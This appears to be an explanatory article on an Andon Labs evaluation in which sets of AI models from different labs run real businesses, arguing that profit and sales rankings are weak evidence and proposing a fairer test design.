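At this stage, profit is a poor guide to which models are best at business. OpenAI's set leads on profit because it lost the least, but it sold nothing. The set with the most sales lost more than twice as much. All 15 lost money, so a model that never opened a business would beat them. Most new businesses spend money before they earn any, so the ranking may change completely once some of the models' businesses find customers.

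The sales figures are only modest evidence in favour of Anthropic's models. If the five businesses with sales were spread at random among the three sets, one set would have at least four of them about one time in 20. The counts for single businesses are even weaker evidence. Santa Picked Up made four sales and Tacky & Bright made none, but two businesses with equal prospects would split four sales this unevenly one time in eight.

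A real market also adds noise that a simulation can remove. An advertising platform might suspend one account by mistake, or a single large order might decide the ranking. Timing matters too, because Santa Picked Up presumably has better prospects in December than in March. Andon Labs can run another model through the same year in the vending simulation, but no one can repeat the conditions of a real market.

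Each model's choice of business idea adds to the uncertainty. Choosing a good business is part of the skill Andon Labs wants to measure, but a model that chooses well and runs the business badly can lose as much as one that does the opposite. Andon Labs could separate the two skills by also running a test in which every model gets the same idea and starting budget but works in a different city of similar size. Swapping the cities for a second round would reduce the chance that a model won because of its location.
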